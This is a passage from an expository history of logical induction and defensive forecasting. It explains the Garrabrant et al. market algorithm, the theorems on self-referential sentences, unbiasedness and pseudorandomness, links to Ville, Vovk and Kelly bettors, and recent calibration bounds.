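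Budgeter first checks whether the original trader's net worth has ever been −b or lower in a world that was plausible at the time. If so, the new version stops trading for good. Otherwise, for each plausible world, Budgeter compares the loss that today's orders would cause with the money left. Suppose the budget is 10 dollars and the trader has already lost 7 in some world, which leaves 3. If today's orders would lose another 12 there, Budgeter reduces all of them to a quarter of their size. It uses the smallest such factor over all plausible worlds. The possible loss depends on today's prices, so the factor does too. It can be written with the operations that traders may use, so the reduced strategy is still continuous.

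Budgeter is also the only one of the three subroutines that uses the published proofs directly. MarketMaker does not need them because it protects its prices in every world. The proofs affect, for example, a trader who buys "1 + 1 = 2" at 0.50 every day. With a budget of 10 dollars, this trader stops after day 20 because by then it could have lost everything. With 50 dollars, it is still trading when the proof appears on day 100. From then on, its purchases carry no risk in any plausible world, so Budgeter leaves them at full size.

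A trader whose possible losses always stay below b is unaffected. By definition, every trader that exploits the market has such a b.

### TradingFirm and the proof

TradingFirm lists the efficient traders by running programs with time limits, as in the construction against polynomial-time gamblers. It goes through every pair of a program and a polynomial, where the polynomial sets the step limit. If the program outputs a valid strategy in time, the trader uses that strategy for the day. Otherwise the trader does nothing that day. Every efficient trader appears on this list.

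Write B(k, b) for the strategy of trader k after Budgeter has applied a budget of b dollars. TradingFirm's own strategy is the sum

2^(−k−b) · B(k, b), over all traders k = 1, 2, 3, ... and all budgets b = 1, 2, 3, ...

The firm includes every budget because the amount a trader needs isn't known in advance. A program can compute the sum even though it has infinitely many terms. Trader k makes no trades before day k, so only the first n traders are active on day n. Budgets larger than anything a trader could have lost so far don't change its orders, so those copies all place the same orders and the program can combine them into one.

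Each copy can lose at most b dollars before weighting, so the firm can lose at most the sum of b · 2^(−k−b) over all k and b, which is 2 dollars.

On each day of the complete algorithm, TradingFirm computes its strategy from the prices of all earlier days, and MarketMaker then sets that day's prices against the strategy. Sentences that the strategy doesn't mention stay at price 0 until an active trader tries to buy them.

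To see that no efficient trader exploits these prices, suppose that trader k, with a budget of b, is w dollars ahead in some plausible world. The firm owns a fraction 2^(−k−b) of this gain, and its other members can have lost at most 2 dollars. The firm is therefore at least w/2^(k+b) − 2 dollars ahead in that world. But MarketMaker has set all the prices against the firm, which therefore cannot be more than 1 dollar ahead in any world. It follows that

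w ≤ 3 · 2^(k+b).

For example, if the fifth trader on the list has a budget of 3 dollars, it can never gain more than 768 dollars. A trader that exploited the market would exceed every such limit with one of its budgets, which is impossible, so the theorem holds.

The limit is always finite, but it grows very quickly along the list. Even with a budget of 1 dollar, the hundredth trader's limit is about 7.6 × 10³⁰ dollars.

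### A sentence about its own price

The market is a program, so a language that can describe computations can also describe the market. We can use a technique due to Kurt Gödel to write a sentence, X(n), that is equivalent to "the price of X(n) on day n is below 0.80".

The sentence is true at a price of 0.70, which then seems much too low, and false at a price of 0.90, which then seems much too high. It behaves like weather that turns rainy exactly when the forecast probability of rain is below a threshold, except that here the outcome depends on the price by logic alone.

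Suppose a trader could buy one share when the price is below 0.80 and sell one share otherwise. MarketMaker's map would then send every price below 0.80 to 1 and every other price to 0, so it would have no fixed point. There would be no *clearing price*, a price at which the trader's trade cannot make a profit, and the trader could gain at least 20 cents a day at any price. MarketMaker can always find a clearing price if the trader's trades vary continuously with the price.

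For sentences of this kind, Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the price of X(n) on day n converges to 0.80 as n grows. For any other rational threshold p between 0 and 1, the price converges to p. A gap of any fixed size can occur on only finitely many days, because otherwise a continuous trader could exploit it. If the price were 0.70 on infinitely many days, X(n) would be true on all of them. The deductive process would eventually publish each of these sentences, because anyone can check it by recomputing that day's prices. A trader could buy at 0.70, wait until the sentence is settled, and repeat this for a gain of 30 cents a share. If the price were 0.90 on infinitely many days, a trader could likewise profit by selling.

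Once the price is extremely close to 0.80, the traders can no longer predict whether its exact value will fall above or below 0.80. The paper compares this to a friend with a precise brain scanner asking how likely you are to give this very claim a probability below 80% at ten o'clock tomorrow. If you become confident that the claim is true, you have a reason to doubt it, and if you become confident that it is false, you have a reason to believe it. Your probability ends up so close to 80% that you can't tell what the scanner will show.

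The market also learns to price ordinary statements about its own prices. For each day n, take the sentence "the price of A on day n is between 0.60 and 0.70". As n grows, the price of that day's sentence on day n approaches 1 if A's price is inside the range and 0 if it is outside, except when A's price is very close to 0.60 or 0.70.

### Recurring unbiasedness

A single price is little evidence of whether the market is biased, so Garrabrant and colleagues study sequences of sentences. An efficient program outputs the nth sentence on day n, and the market must price it that day, however long a proof or disproof will take. Assume that each sentence can be proved or disproved from the axioms. Let p(n) be the price of the nth sentence on day n, and let y(n) be 1 if the sentence is provable and 0 if its negation is.

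An examiner who is looking for bias gives each day a weight w(n) between 0 and 1. An efficient program must be able to write these weights as formulas of the kind traders use, so they may depend continuously on the prices up to that day. Their total must be infinite. The bias after n days is the weighted average error,

(w(1)(p(1) − y(1)) + ... + w(n)(p(n) − y(n))) / (w(1) + ... + w(n)).

By the theorem of *recurring unbiasedness*, this average comes arbitrarily close to 0 infinitely often, so if it converges, its limit is 0. An examiner can use weights with smooth edges, like the windows in defensive forecasting, to pick out the days with prices near 0.30. If the frequency of true sentences on those days converges, its limit must be near 0.30.

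The theorem cannot guarantee that the bias always converges, as an example with the digits of pi shows. The sentences come in clusters of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on. All the sentences in a cluster are equivalent, and they are true if a certain digit of pi is even. From the fourth cluster on, the digits are too far out for any computer to work out. A reasoner who can't predict the digits should price each of these sentences at 0.50. But the latest complete cluster always contains about 90% of all the sentences so far. The share of true sentences therefore keeps swinging from above 90% to below 10% and back, and the average error is close to 0 only when that share is near 50%.

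To prove the theorem, suppose the prices are persistently too low, so that from some day on the bias stays below −2ε for some ε > 0. Trader k starts on day k and buys ε/(1 + k) shares a day, multiplied by the day's weight, until it has bought one share in total. The daily amounts are so small that the purchase takes a long time, so the days before the trader started can account for less than ε of the average gain. Once all the sentences are settled, the trader has therefore made at least ε on its one share in every possible world.

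There is one such trader for every starting day. Another trader could make all their purchases, reducing new ones while too much money is tied up in old ones, and so gain without limit. The bias therefore cannot stay below −2ε, and for the same reason it cannot stay above 2ε. As the total weight grows, the bias changes less and less each day, so it cannot cross 0 without coming close to it. It must therefore come close to 0 again and again.

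The bias does converge to 0 if the examiner puts weight only on days far enough apart that an efficient program can find out whether the sentence from one such day is true before the next such day comes. Similarly, in the ordinary forecasting game, each outcome is known before the next forecast.

### Sequences that look random

For some sequences the market's prices must be right individually, not just on average. Suppose the nth sentence says that a certain remote digit of pi is a 7, where the positions again grow too fast for anyone to compute the digits in time. Garrabrant and colleagues call a sequence *pseudorandom* with frequency p if the weighted share of true sentences converges to p for every weighting an examiner could use. This extends von Mises's requirement on selection rules to rules that may select a fraction of a round and take the market's prices into account. They prove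 that the price of the nth sentence on day n then converges to p. If the digits of pi are as unpredictable as they seem, the price of "this digit is a 7" tends to 0.10.

The trader behind this theorem profits from prices that are too low. Suppose that p is 0.10 but the price falls below 0.06 on infinitely many days. The trader buys nothing at prices of 0.08 or more, and buys gradually more as the price falls from 0.08 to 0.06. To avoid tying up more and more money in sentences that take years to settle, it holds at most one share in total across all unsettled sentences.

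An efficient trader may not have time to find out which sentences are still open, so on day n it runs each check for only n steps and treats the sentence as open if the check hasn't finished. It eventually learns of each published proof, though possibly long after publication. Each sentence it recognizes as settled makes room for new purchases, and since the price keeps dropping below 0.06, the total number of shares it buys grows without limit.

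The amounts the trader buys qualify as weights in the definition of a pseudorandom sequence, so the fraction of its shares that pay out must converge to 0.10. After buying 10,000 shares, the trader has paid at most 800 dollars. If the fraction is within 0.01 of its limit by then, at least 900 of the shares are in true sentences, and at most one of these is still open. The trader is then at least 99 dollars ahead in every plausible world, and its lead keeps growing as it buys more. This would exploit the market, so the price can fall below 0.06 on only finitely many days. The same holds for any other price below 0.10, and a similar argument with a trader who sells rules out prices that are too high.

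If every sentence in the sequence is a theorem, the share of true sentences is 1 under any weighting, so the sequence is pseudorandom with frequency 1 and its prices must converge to 1. For example, a program might always output 0, 1 or 2 even though the axioms cannot prove this in general. Running the program on input n proves the statement "the output on n is 0, 1 or 2", but this may take far longer than n days. The market's price for the nth statement on day n still approaches 1 as n grows.

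The clusters of sentences about even digits are not pseudorandom in this sense, because the frequency of true sentences doesn't converge. To include them, Garrabrant and colleagues consider only *patient* weightings, which put a limited total weight on any stretch of days from n to f(n), for a chosen function f that may grow very quickly. A patient weighting cannot give a large cluster much more influence than a small one. If the digits are unpredictable, the weighted share of true sentences then converges to one half, and a stronger version of the theorem shows that the prices of new sentences tend to 0.50.

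## What logical induction shares with the earlier work and what it adds

Under a few restrictions, logical induction reduces to the game between Forecaster, Skeptic and Reality. This reduction shows how much of the 2016 theorem could have been proved by 2005, and which parts have no counterpart in the older game.

### A market with one sentence a day

Suppose a language's basic sentences are "outcome 1 is 1", "outcome 2 is 1" and so on. On day n the market prices the nth sentence, and a trader may trade only that sentence, up to some fixed number of shares. On day n + 1 the deductive process publishes only that sentence or its negation. Garrabrant and colleagues point out that their framework doesn't depend on logic, and that the basic sentences could also describe the bits of a webcam image.

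On day n all plausible worlds agree about the earlier outcomes, because the process has published them. Only outcome n is undecided, so the trader has two possible net worths. Suppose a trader makes the same trades as Skeptic in the three-round example, buying one share at 0.50, selling two at 0.80 and buying four at 0.30, and the outcomes are 1, 0 and 0.

| Day | Net worth if the outcome is 1 | Net worth if the outcome is 0 | Skeptic's capital after the outcome |
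|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | −0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.10 | 2.10 | 2.10 |
| 3 | 4.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

The last column shows the capital of a Skeptic who starts with nothing and makes the same trades. It equals one of the two net worths, and the other differs from it by one dollar for each share traded that day. If the trader never trades more than ten shares a day, every plausible net worth is therefore within 10 dollars of Skeptic's capital. The net worths are then bounded below and unbounded above exactly when the capital is, so the trader exploits the market exactly when Skeptic beats the forecaster.

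The three parts of the algorithm also take forms familiar from the earlier work. MarketMaker is given a single stake function S(p) and must find a price p at which S(p)(y − p) is at most 2^(−n) for both outcomes y. By Takemura's theorem, some price keeps this gain at or below zero, and MarketMaker allows the small error only because it searches through rational prices. Budgeter has only two worlds to check, so it enforces the old rule that a gambler may not bet more money than it has. TradingFirm is Ville's merged gambler, applied to a list of polynomial-time strategies like the one in Schnorr's construction.

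By 2005, it was possible to construct a computable forecaster that no polynomial-time gambler with continuous, bounded stakes can beat. This would have required only merging a list of such gamblers and applying Takemura's theorem to the combined gambler.

### Where the reduction needs its conditions

The limit on stakes is essential. Suppose every outcome is 0 and the price on day n is 2^(−n). A trader who buys n shares on day n spends ½ + 2/4 + 3/8 + ... = 2 dollars in total and never gets any of it back. As Skeptic, this trader has lost 2 dollars. But on day n the process has not yet published the outcome, so the n shares still pay in some plausible world. The trader's net worth in that world is at least n − 2 dollars, which grows without limit, so the trader exploits the market. With unlimited stakes, the logical induction criterion thus rules out some prices that approach certainty very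 quickly, even if they turn out to be right.

Prompt publication matters too. If each result takes ten days to appear, ten bets are open at a time, and a trader may have up to 1,024 possible net worths on one day. If some results never appear, the number of open bets can grow without limit.

Skeptic also sees every outcome, whereas a trader's program receives only the number of the day, and its strategy can refer only to prices. The trader must compute past outcomes or infer them from the current prices of old sentences. The reduction is exact only if the programs also receive the list of published outcomes. The proof still holds with this change, because it requires only a program that lists the traders and computes their strategies.

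Logical induction restricts Reality slightly, because a deductive process must be a program. That program may still use the announced prices, so the definition allows the 1985 adversary, who makes it rain exactly when the forecast is below 0.50.

### The parts side by side

| | Ville | Schnorr | Levin | Foster and Vohra | Defensive forecasting | Logical induction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is tested | Reality's outcomes | Reality's outcomes | Forecaster | Forecaster | Forecaster | the market |
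| Class of gamblers | countably many, which a given language can express | lower semicomputable, computable or polynomial-time | lower semicomputable tests | none, only a calibration score | any known continuous strategy | all polynomial-time traders with continuous strategies |
| Limit on losses | capital never below 0 | capital never below 0 | payoff never below 0 | none | none in Takemura's theorem; accounts never below 0 in applications | a budget that holds in every plausible world |
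| How gamblers merge | shrinking weights | shrinking weights | shrinking weights | one score adds up the errors of all forecasts | weighted accounts or a kernel | shrinking weights over traders and budgets |
| What breaks the circle of price and bet | no circle, since the price is given | no circle, since the price is given | semicontinuous tests and a fixed point | random forecasts | continuous stakes and a root | continuous trades and a fixed point |
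| Are the forecasts computable? | given in advance | given in advance | no | yes, with random draws | yes, if the strategy is | yes, but very slowly |

*Defensive forecasting and competitive on-line prediction* (Vovk, 2006) describes continuity and randomness as two natural "cheats" for getting round the adversary of 1985. Logical induction relies on continuity. Garrabrant and colleagues also mention a variant with randomness, in which traders never see the prices but draw random truth values for sentences, with the prices as probabilities. The market must almost surely avoid being exploited by these traders.

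No program can compute the probabilities that pass Levin's universal test. Logical induction avoids this problem by giving the traders less computing time than the program that sets the prices. Traders that take longer to run can therefore still exploit those prices. If the market prices "this remote digit of pi is a 7" at about 0.10, a trader with enough time to compute the digits can buy only the true sentences and gain about 90 cents on each.

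No program can compute the limits of the prices, though. A program that could would be able to go through all the sentences of arithmetic, each time adding the sentence or its negation, whichever is more probable given the earlier choices. This would produce a complete and consistent extension of the axioms, which Gödel's incompleteness theorem implies no program can do.

These limiting prices also resemble a neutral measure in giving every computable sequence of bits a positive probability. Garrabrant and colleagues add new basic sentences about which the axioms imply nothing, and treat them as a sequence of unknown bits. They compare the limiting prices with the *universal semimeasure*, an uncomputable predictor from Ray Solomonoff's theory of induction (1964) that combines all computable predictors and favours simple ones. For every finite string of bits, the limiting price is at least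 a fixed fraction of the probability that the universal semimeasure assigns. The universal semimeasure gives every computable sequence a positive probability, so the limiting prices do too.

### Bets without a settlement date

In the earlier games, Reality settles each bet before the next one is placed. A bet on an arithmetical sentence may stay open for an unknown time or forever, so logical induction values a trader's holdings in every plausible world.

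Even a trader that is certain to win in the end has its money tied up until its bets pay off. If it keeps investing, its possible losses may grow without limit before the first gains arrive, and then it doesn't count as exploiting the market. Garrabrant and colleagues address this with a general lemma. A trader has a return of 10% if, in every world consistent with the axioms, its eventual net worth is at least 10 cents for each share it ever traded. If an efficient program can produce an endless series of such traders, and a strategy can calculate from the prices how many shares each of them will trade, then the number of shares per trader must tend to zero along the series.

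The proof uses one trader that copies all the others. This trader makes each new investment smaller when it holds many shares in investments that have not yet paid off. Its possible losses stay bounded, and if the investments did not shrink towards zero, its gains would be unlimited. The market therefore cannot keep offering guaranteed returns of a fixed size that an efficient program can find, however long they take to pay. The lemma serves the same purpose as adding up Skeptic's capital round by round in the earlier theory.

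### Linked sentences

Forecaster usually prices one event at a time, while a market in logical sentences has to price many related sentences together. Suppose an efficient program writes down seven sentences each day, and the axioms imply that exactly three of them are true, but finding out which three takes years. The sum of each day's seven prices must then approach 3 over time. If the sum stayed at 2.8, a trader could buy one share of each sentence for a total of $2.80 and eventually collect $3, without judging whether any particular sentence is true.

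Garrabrant and colleagues see an important difference between logical induction and methods that combine expert forecasts. An expert in those methods predicts the events, but a trader need only notice that two prices don't fit together. Many traders, each with one narrow skill, can therefore produce prices that respect many constraints. The algorithm receives no information about what the sentences mean. For example, the deductive process might publish only that sentence 92305 or sentence 19666 is true, and that sentence 8517 is false.

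### Prices of future prices

In Shafer and Vovk's game, Forecaster prices the next outcome and need not predict later forecasts. A logical inductor also prices sentences about its own later prices, so traders can bet on how those prices will change.

The prices of sentences such as "the price of A on day 1,000 will be above 0.60" determine the market's expected price for A on day 1,000. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the difference between the nth sentence's price on day n and its expected price on a later day approaches zero as n grows. This is Ville's averaging condition for martingales, applied to the market's prices instead of a gambler's capital. If a sentence's price were 0.50 today and its expected later price were 0.70, a trader could buy it today and bet against the expected rise.

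"Logical Induction" also proves, roughly, that the market's current probability for a sentence, conditional on its later probability being above 95%, is at least 95%. Sentences that contradict their own price need an exception. For example, the sentence "my price on day 1,000 will be below 0.50" is false if its price that day is 0.50 or more, so nobody should defer to that price. The theorem therefore replaces the sharp condition "above 95%" with one that takes effect gradually, for the same reason that traders' strategies must be continuous.

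### Selection rules and calibration

The pseudorandomness theorem reverses von Mises's approach. Von Mises took the price as given and asked which sequences keep the same frequency under all selection rules, whereas the theorem starts with the truth values and derives the price from them. Its weightings, like Church's computable selection rules, form a countable set, so a sequence of truth values decided by tosses of a biased coin is almost surely pseudorandom.

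Ville's objection to von Mises's definition also applies to this theorem. Suppose the frequency of true sentences is 1/2 under all the weightings, but true sentences always outnumber false ones, by a margin that grows like the fourth root of the number of days. The theorem implies only that the prices tend to 0.50. If they were exactly 0.50 and each result appeared the next day, a trader who bought one share a day would make a profit of half the margin, which would grow without limit, as it would on Ville's own sequence.

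The full logical induction criterion forbids this. The amounts by which the prices exceed 0.50 must repeatedly add up to enough to cancel all but a bounded part of the trader's gain. After a million days, this requires an average price of only about 0.500016. Unlike the theorem, the criterion depends on total gains rather than average ones, which makes it a descendant of Ville's test.

The unbiasedness theorem corresponds to calibration. Logical inductors satisfy it without randomness because their examiners use smooth-edged windows like those in defensive forecasting. Foster and Vohra's forecaster achieves a small calibration error after a number of days that one can calculate in advance, whereas the unbiasedness theorem gives no rate. Without prompt feedback, the theorem does not guarantee that the bias converges.

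Calibration is as weak a sign of knowledge in logical induction as it is in weather forecasting. Garrabrant and colleagues note that a reasoner can improve its calibration at 80% by giving that probability to some sentences that are certainly true. They therefore emphasize unbiasedness under all the weightings, a condition the reasoner would fail if an efficient program could pick out those sentences.

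### Good forecasts and bad decisions

Vovk gives an example in which perfect forecasts lead to poor decisions. A decision maker repeatedly chooses 0 or 1, and Reality always makes the outcome equal to the choice. Choosing 0 loses 1 if the outcome is 0 and 2 if it is 1. Choosing 1 loses 2 if the outcome is 0 and nothing if it is 1. A decision maker who believes that the outcome will always be 0 chooses 0 and loses 1 every time. The outcomes confirm the belief, so no gambler can profit by betting against it, although choosing 1 every time would have lost nothing.

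Betting tests cannot detect this mistake, because they compare forecasts only with what happened. Logical induction has a similar gap. A program comparing its options may need to consider what would follow if it produced an output that, as a matter of logic, it will not produce. Garrabrant and colleagues have no guarantee that a logical inductor's probabilities are reasonable in such cases, since the price of a disprovable sentence tends to 0.

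### A market of Kelly bettors

Garrabrant and colleagues present *Learning Performance of Prediction Markets with Kelly Bettors*, a 2012 paper by Alina Beygelzimer, John Langford and David Pennock, as the earlier work closest to their use of prices. They describe their own results as extending its idea to every sentence of a formal language.

A *Kelly bettor*, named after John Kelly, divides all available money between the two sides of a bet in proportion to their probabilities. This strategy makes wealth grow fastest in the long run if the probabilities are right. Ville's gambler who put the fraction (r + 1)/(n + 2) on heads bet the same way.

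Suppose two Kelly bettors have 50 cents each and give rain probabilities of 0.80 and 0.40. The first spends 40 cents on rain and 10 cents on dry weather, and the second spends 20 cents on rain and 30 cents on dry weather. At prices of 0.60 for rain and 0.40 for dry weather, together they buy one share of each. Whichever share wins pays $1, the total they spent, so the market needs no outside money. The price of 0.60 is the average of their two probabilities, weighted by wealth.

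If it rains, the first bettor has about 67 cents and the second about 33. If both keep the same probabilities the next day, the price is 0.67. The bettors' shares of the total wealth change exactly as Bayes's rule would change the weights of two hypotheses, so the bettor with the better forecasts gains influence over the price.

This market is also an example of defensive forecasting. At prices below 0.60 the two bettors together want to buy rain shares, and above 0.60 they want to sell. Their combined stake is zero at 0.60, which is the price the forecaster in Takemura's theorem would choose.

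Chernov and colleagues prove a more general result of this kind. They show that, under mild conditions, defensive forecasting makes the same predictions as Vovk's Aggregating Algorithm, which weights experts in a Bayesian way according to their past performance. They call this agreement surprising because the two methods have such different origins. Researchers who start from Bayesian mixtures or prediction markets can thus arrive at the same procedures as those who start from Ville's gamblers.

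### Precursor or influence?

The reduction establishes that defensive forecasting is a precursor of logical induction, meaning that it contained an idea before the later work did. There is little evidence that it was also an influence, which would require the later authors to have learned from it, directly or through others.

The 2016 paper cites nothing by Ville, Schnorr, Shafer, Vovk, Foster or Vohra. Its only citation of Levin is a 1970 survey of complexity and randomness, written with Alexander Zvonkin six years before the paper on neutral measures. It also cites a 2011 paper on algorithmic randomness by Antonín Kučera and André Nies, so the authors knew some of the field that grew out of Schnorr's work. It traces calibration to Pascal and does not mention the literature that began with Dawid, Foster and Vohra.

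*Logical Induction* calls Dutch book arguments a key inspiration for its criterion and describes its algorithm as a Solomonoff-style approach to logical uncertainty. It also credits the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's argument that philosophers should pay attention to computational complexity with encouraging the restriction to efficient traders. By contrast, Chernov and colleagues describe defensive forecasting as a combination of game-theoretic probability, Levin and Gács's neutral measures, and Foster and Vohra's calibration.

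In an online discussion of logical induction, one commenter wrote that it would be appropriate to mention defensive forecasting as a historical precursor. Another believed that a device known as Vovk's trick had influenced logical induction, but gave no evidence. The trick lets an expert with no opinion on a question copy the forecaster's prediction, which leaves the expert's weight unchanged. Chernov and colleagues also study the general case, in which an expert's advice can depend on the forecaster's own price. Traders in logical induction can similarly react to today's prices, although a trader with no opinion can choose not to trade.

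In a third exchange, a reader asked whether people working on logical induction knew Shafer and Vovk's theory, since the mechanisms seemed alike. The person who replied had heard of it but not yet looked into it, and said Sam Eisenstat was reading it. The 2016 paper thanks Eisenstat for comments and discussions, but this exchange took place after logical induction was developed and does not show what the paper's authors had read. Neither commenter who linked the two theories quoted the paper's authors.

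The earlier work may still have influenced "Logical Induction" indirectly. "Logical Induction" shares three of its five authors with an earlier 2016 paper on online learning with unbounded delays, and online learning includes prediction with expert advice, which Vovk helped to found. Independent discovery is also plausible, since Vovk's 2006 lecture lists Kakade and Foster's 2004 paper as a rediscovery of the same idea, Levin's continuity approach.

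## 2009 to 2026: convergence rates, computing costs and wider betting criteria

The logical induction criterion limits how much each efficient trader can gain over all time, but it does not guarantee good prices on day 1,000. A market that set its prices at random for a billion days and then followed the 2016 algorithm would still be a logical inductor.

In the logical induction algorithm, trader k does nothing before day k, so on any given day almost all the traders have had no effect on the prices. In an online exchange, one critic imagined changing the algorithm to stop adding traders after some unimaginably large number. The changed market would fail the criterion, and the theorems that Garrabrant and colleagues derive from it would no longer apply, yet no price would change for longer than anyone could wait. The critic concluded that the criterion cannot explain what is good about the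 prices on an actual day, and compared the proof to finding a root of a function by trying every fraction in an arbitrary order, which eventually gets as close as one likes but is useless. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) makes a related complaint, that the theory gives no effective estimate of how much computation a reasoner needs for a task.

### A limit that holds in every round

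Vanessa Kosoy, who had adapted the algorithm from logic to ordinary forecasting in *Forecasting using incomplete models* (Kosoy, 2017), replied that no forecaster could meet part of this demand. Two patterns that agree for a million days and then differ look the same on day 1,000, so no forecaster can learn every pattern by the same date. Bayesian reasoning has the same limitation, because how fast it learns depends on the prior probability of the correct hypothesis.

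Kosoy also pointed out that the proof gives a limit on each gambler's gains that holds in every round. As in the 2016 algorithm, the forecaster merges many gamblers, each in several copies with different budgets. Let w(k) be the weight of gambler k and v(c) the weight of a copy with a budget of c dollars. If gambler k's possible losses have stayed below b dollars so far, then

gain of gambler k ≤ C / (w(k) · Z(b)),

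where Z(b) is the total weight of all budgets above b, and C is the sum of w(j)·v(c)·c over all gamblers j and budgets c. C is the most that all the copies together can lose. The argument is otherwise that of the 2016 proof, except that it adds up gambler k's gains in every copy with a budget above b, since those copies all place its original bets.

Kosoy's paper uses the weights 1/k² for the kth gambler and 1/c³ for a budget of c dollars, which makes C about 2.71. If the hundredth gambler's possible losses stay below one dollar, it can gain at most about 134,000 dollars. The limit for the hundredth trader is 7.6 × 10³⁰ dollars with the weights in the 2016 algorithm.

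Such a limit caps the number of times a forecaster can repeat a mistake. Suppose a fault in the prices lets the hundredth gambler earn 10% on all its money, and every bet pays off before the next one. After 124 such occasions, one dollar would have grown to more than 134,000, which is above the limit, so the fault can occur at most 123 times. The limit grows quickly for gamblers further down the list, but the maximum number of occasions grows only with the limit's logarithm. Kosoy suggested giving each gambler a weight that halves with every extra bit in its program, as in Solomonoff's theory. A gambler with a 1,000-bit program could then profit from such a fault at most about 7,300 times.

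This answers much of the objection for forecasts of weather or coin tosses. Someone who stops adding gamblers after the first N keeps the limits for those N. The limit of 123 occasions doesn't give a date by which the fault will have disappeared, since the occasions may be spread over any length of time. The answer is weaker for logical sentences, because a trader may wait years for a proof and cannot reinvest its winnings in the meantime. If the trader gains a flat 10 cents on each occasion, the limit of 134,000 dollars allows more than a million occasions.

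The two sides ended up close to agreement. The critic agreed that results for a well-chosen order of gamblers would be interesting, but thought they would depend mostly on the choice of order. Kosoy agreed that the criterion alone is too weak, and expected that cumulative bounds like those in prediction with expert advice could be proved for the forecasting version.

### Calibration over a fixed number of days

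Researchers know much more about finite-time performance for the narrower goal of calibration. The total calibration error over T days is T times the calibration score. Hart's proof of Foster and Vohra's theorem gives a score of 1/N after N³ days, so the total error is at most of the order T^(2/3), which is 10,000 for a million days.

No one improved on that exponent for more than two decades. It balances the two kinds of error in Hart's proof, from rounding and from chance.

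Dagan and colleagues found in 2025 that Forecaster can do better by making rounding errors cancel. Suppose the chance of rain is 41% for a while and Forecaster announces 0.40. The accumulated error at 0.40 grows by an average of 0.01 a day. If the chance later falls to 39%, Forecaster can announce 0.40 again and reduce the error by an average of 0.01 a day. If the chance rises to 45% instead, announcing 0.40 would add to the error.

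A board game models how the amount of error Forecaster can cancel depends on the way Reality moves the probability. The board is a row of n empty cells, each standing for a narrow range of probabilities. In each round, one player, the *pointer*, chooses an empty cell. The other player, the *labeler*, may then erase minus signs to the left of that cell and plus signs to its right, and must write a plus or a minus in the chosen cell. A plus means Forecaster rounds down, which leaves a positive error, and a minus means Forecaster rounds up. The signs the labeler may erase represent the errors Forecaster can now cancel. The pointer tries to keep as many signs as possible on the board.

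If the pointer always moves to the right, the labeler can write only minuses and erase all but the last. But the pointer can react to the labels. On a board of seven cells, it chooses cell 4 first. If the labeler writes a plus, the pointer moves to cell 6, which doesn't endanger a plus on its left. If the labeler writes a minus there, the pointer moves back to cell 5. All three signs survive, and the same strategy preserves k signs on a board of 2ᵏ − 1 cells. Better strategies for the pointer save far more signs.

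Dai and Fishelson (2026), in *Explicit Asymptotic Bounds for Sequential Calibration Beyond T^(2/3)*, improved the labeler's strategy. It divides the board into halves, and each half into halves again, and counts the requests in each. Suppose both halves have received many requests and a new one arrives on the right. This wipes out every minus on the left, so the labeler can afford more minuses and leans towards them for a while. After t rounds on n cells, the number of surviving signs is at most of the order nᵅtᵝ, where α is about 0.008 and β about 0.957. With ε = 1 − α − β, Dai and Fishelson prove that Forecaster can keep the total calibration error to the order of

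T^((2 + ε)/(3 + 2ε)).

The exponent would be 2/3 if ε were 0, but ε is about 0.034, which gives T^0.662942288, the first explicit exponent below 2/3. If the constant factors were equal, the new bound would be 5% lower than the old one after a million days and half as large only after about 10⁸¹ days.

Like Hart's minimax argument, this one proves that a strategy exists without giving a practical way to compute it. Zhang's *Efficient Sequential Calibration with O(T^(2/3−ε)) Error Bound* (2026) gives an algorithm that replaces the unknown probability with an estimate, runs the procedure of Dagan and colleagues on the estimate, and corrects the difference between estimates and outcomes with a method based on Blackwell's theorem. Its total running time is of the order T^(7/2) log T, so a million days would take about 2 × 10²² steps even with a constant factor of 1. Foster's 1999 algorithm needs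 far less computation, but its error is of the order T^(2/3).

If the outcomes are tosses of a fair coin, the total calibration error is at least of order √T, because chance alone makes the number of heads vary by that much. In 2021 Qiao and Valiant raised this lower bound to T^0.528 using strategies for the pointer, and Dagan and colleagues later raised it to T^0.54389. The higher bound holds even if Reality fixes all the outcomes without seeing the forecasts.

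| Kind of error | Best lower bound | Best upper bound | Over a million days, ignoring constants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary calibration | T^0.54389 | T^0.66294 | between 1,800 and 9,500 |
| Smoothed calibration | √T | √T | 1,000 |

The second row was settled in November 2026. Smoothed calibration weights the errors by a continuous function of the forecast, and the kernel algorithm already kept the total below about 2.4√T. Against a fair coin, Forecaster can do better than √T and keep the total extremely small by shifting each forecast slightly away from 0.50 to offset the accumulated error. Until recently, the best proof showed only that Reality can force an error of the order T^(1/3).

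In *A Matching Lower Bound for Online Smooth Calibration*, Ji and Gu (2026) closed the gap with a strategy for Reality that penalizes such corrections. Let S be the sum of Forecaster's errors so far. For T = 90,000, Reality makes it rain with probability 0.50 + S/400. If S is 20, the chance of rain is 0.55, so Forecaster must announce more than 0.55 to bring S down on average.

An announcement of 0.551 reduces S by 0.001 on average. But if an examiner weights each error by 0.50 − p, where p is the forecast, the same announcement raises the weighted total by an average of 0.051 × 0.001. Against a fair coin, a forecast of 0.501 would reduce S by the same amount and raise the weighted total by only 0.001 × 0.001, which is 51 times less. If Forecaster makes no corrections, S behaves like a random walk and is likely to reach 100 or −100 eventually. From then on, Reality repeats one outcome, rain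 if S is positive and dry weather if it is negative, so S can never move back toward zero. Whatever Forecaster does, the expected error is at least 0.058√T, or about 17 over these 90,000 days. Ji and Gu developed the proof partly with GPT-6 Astra.

### Forecasters with limited time

All these guarantees require computation, and a demanding test can require a lot of it. *The Complexity of Forecast Testing* (Fortnow and Vohra, 2009) presents the factoring test, which a fast forecaster cannot pass without knowledge unless factoring is easy. It also shows that for any reasonable time limit there is a test, only polynomially slower than the limit, that no ignorant forecaster within the limit can pass. Sandroni's theorem that an ignorant forecaster can pass any finite test therefore depends on unlimited computing power.

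In a working-paper version, passing the test requires Forecaster to play one side of an *interactive proof*, a dialogue in which a powerful prover convinces a checker with little computing time. An ignorant forecaster who passed could solve every problem solvable with a polynomial amount of memory, however long the computation takes. Calibration tests are much easier to pass. *Expressible inspections* (2013) notes that researchers have found a polynomial-time method of passing each one without knowledge.

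For one yes-or-no event, defensive forecasting also takes little computation, because Perdomo and Recht find the price by repeatedly halving the range of possible prices, as in the 2005 experiments. With many possible outcomes, there is no such range to halve, and the forecaster has to find a fixed point in many dimensions.

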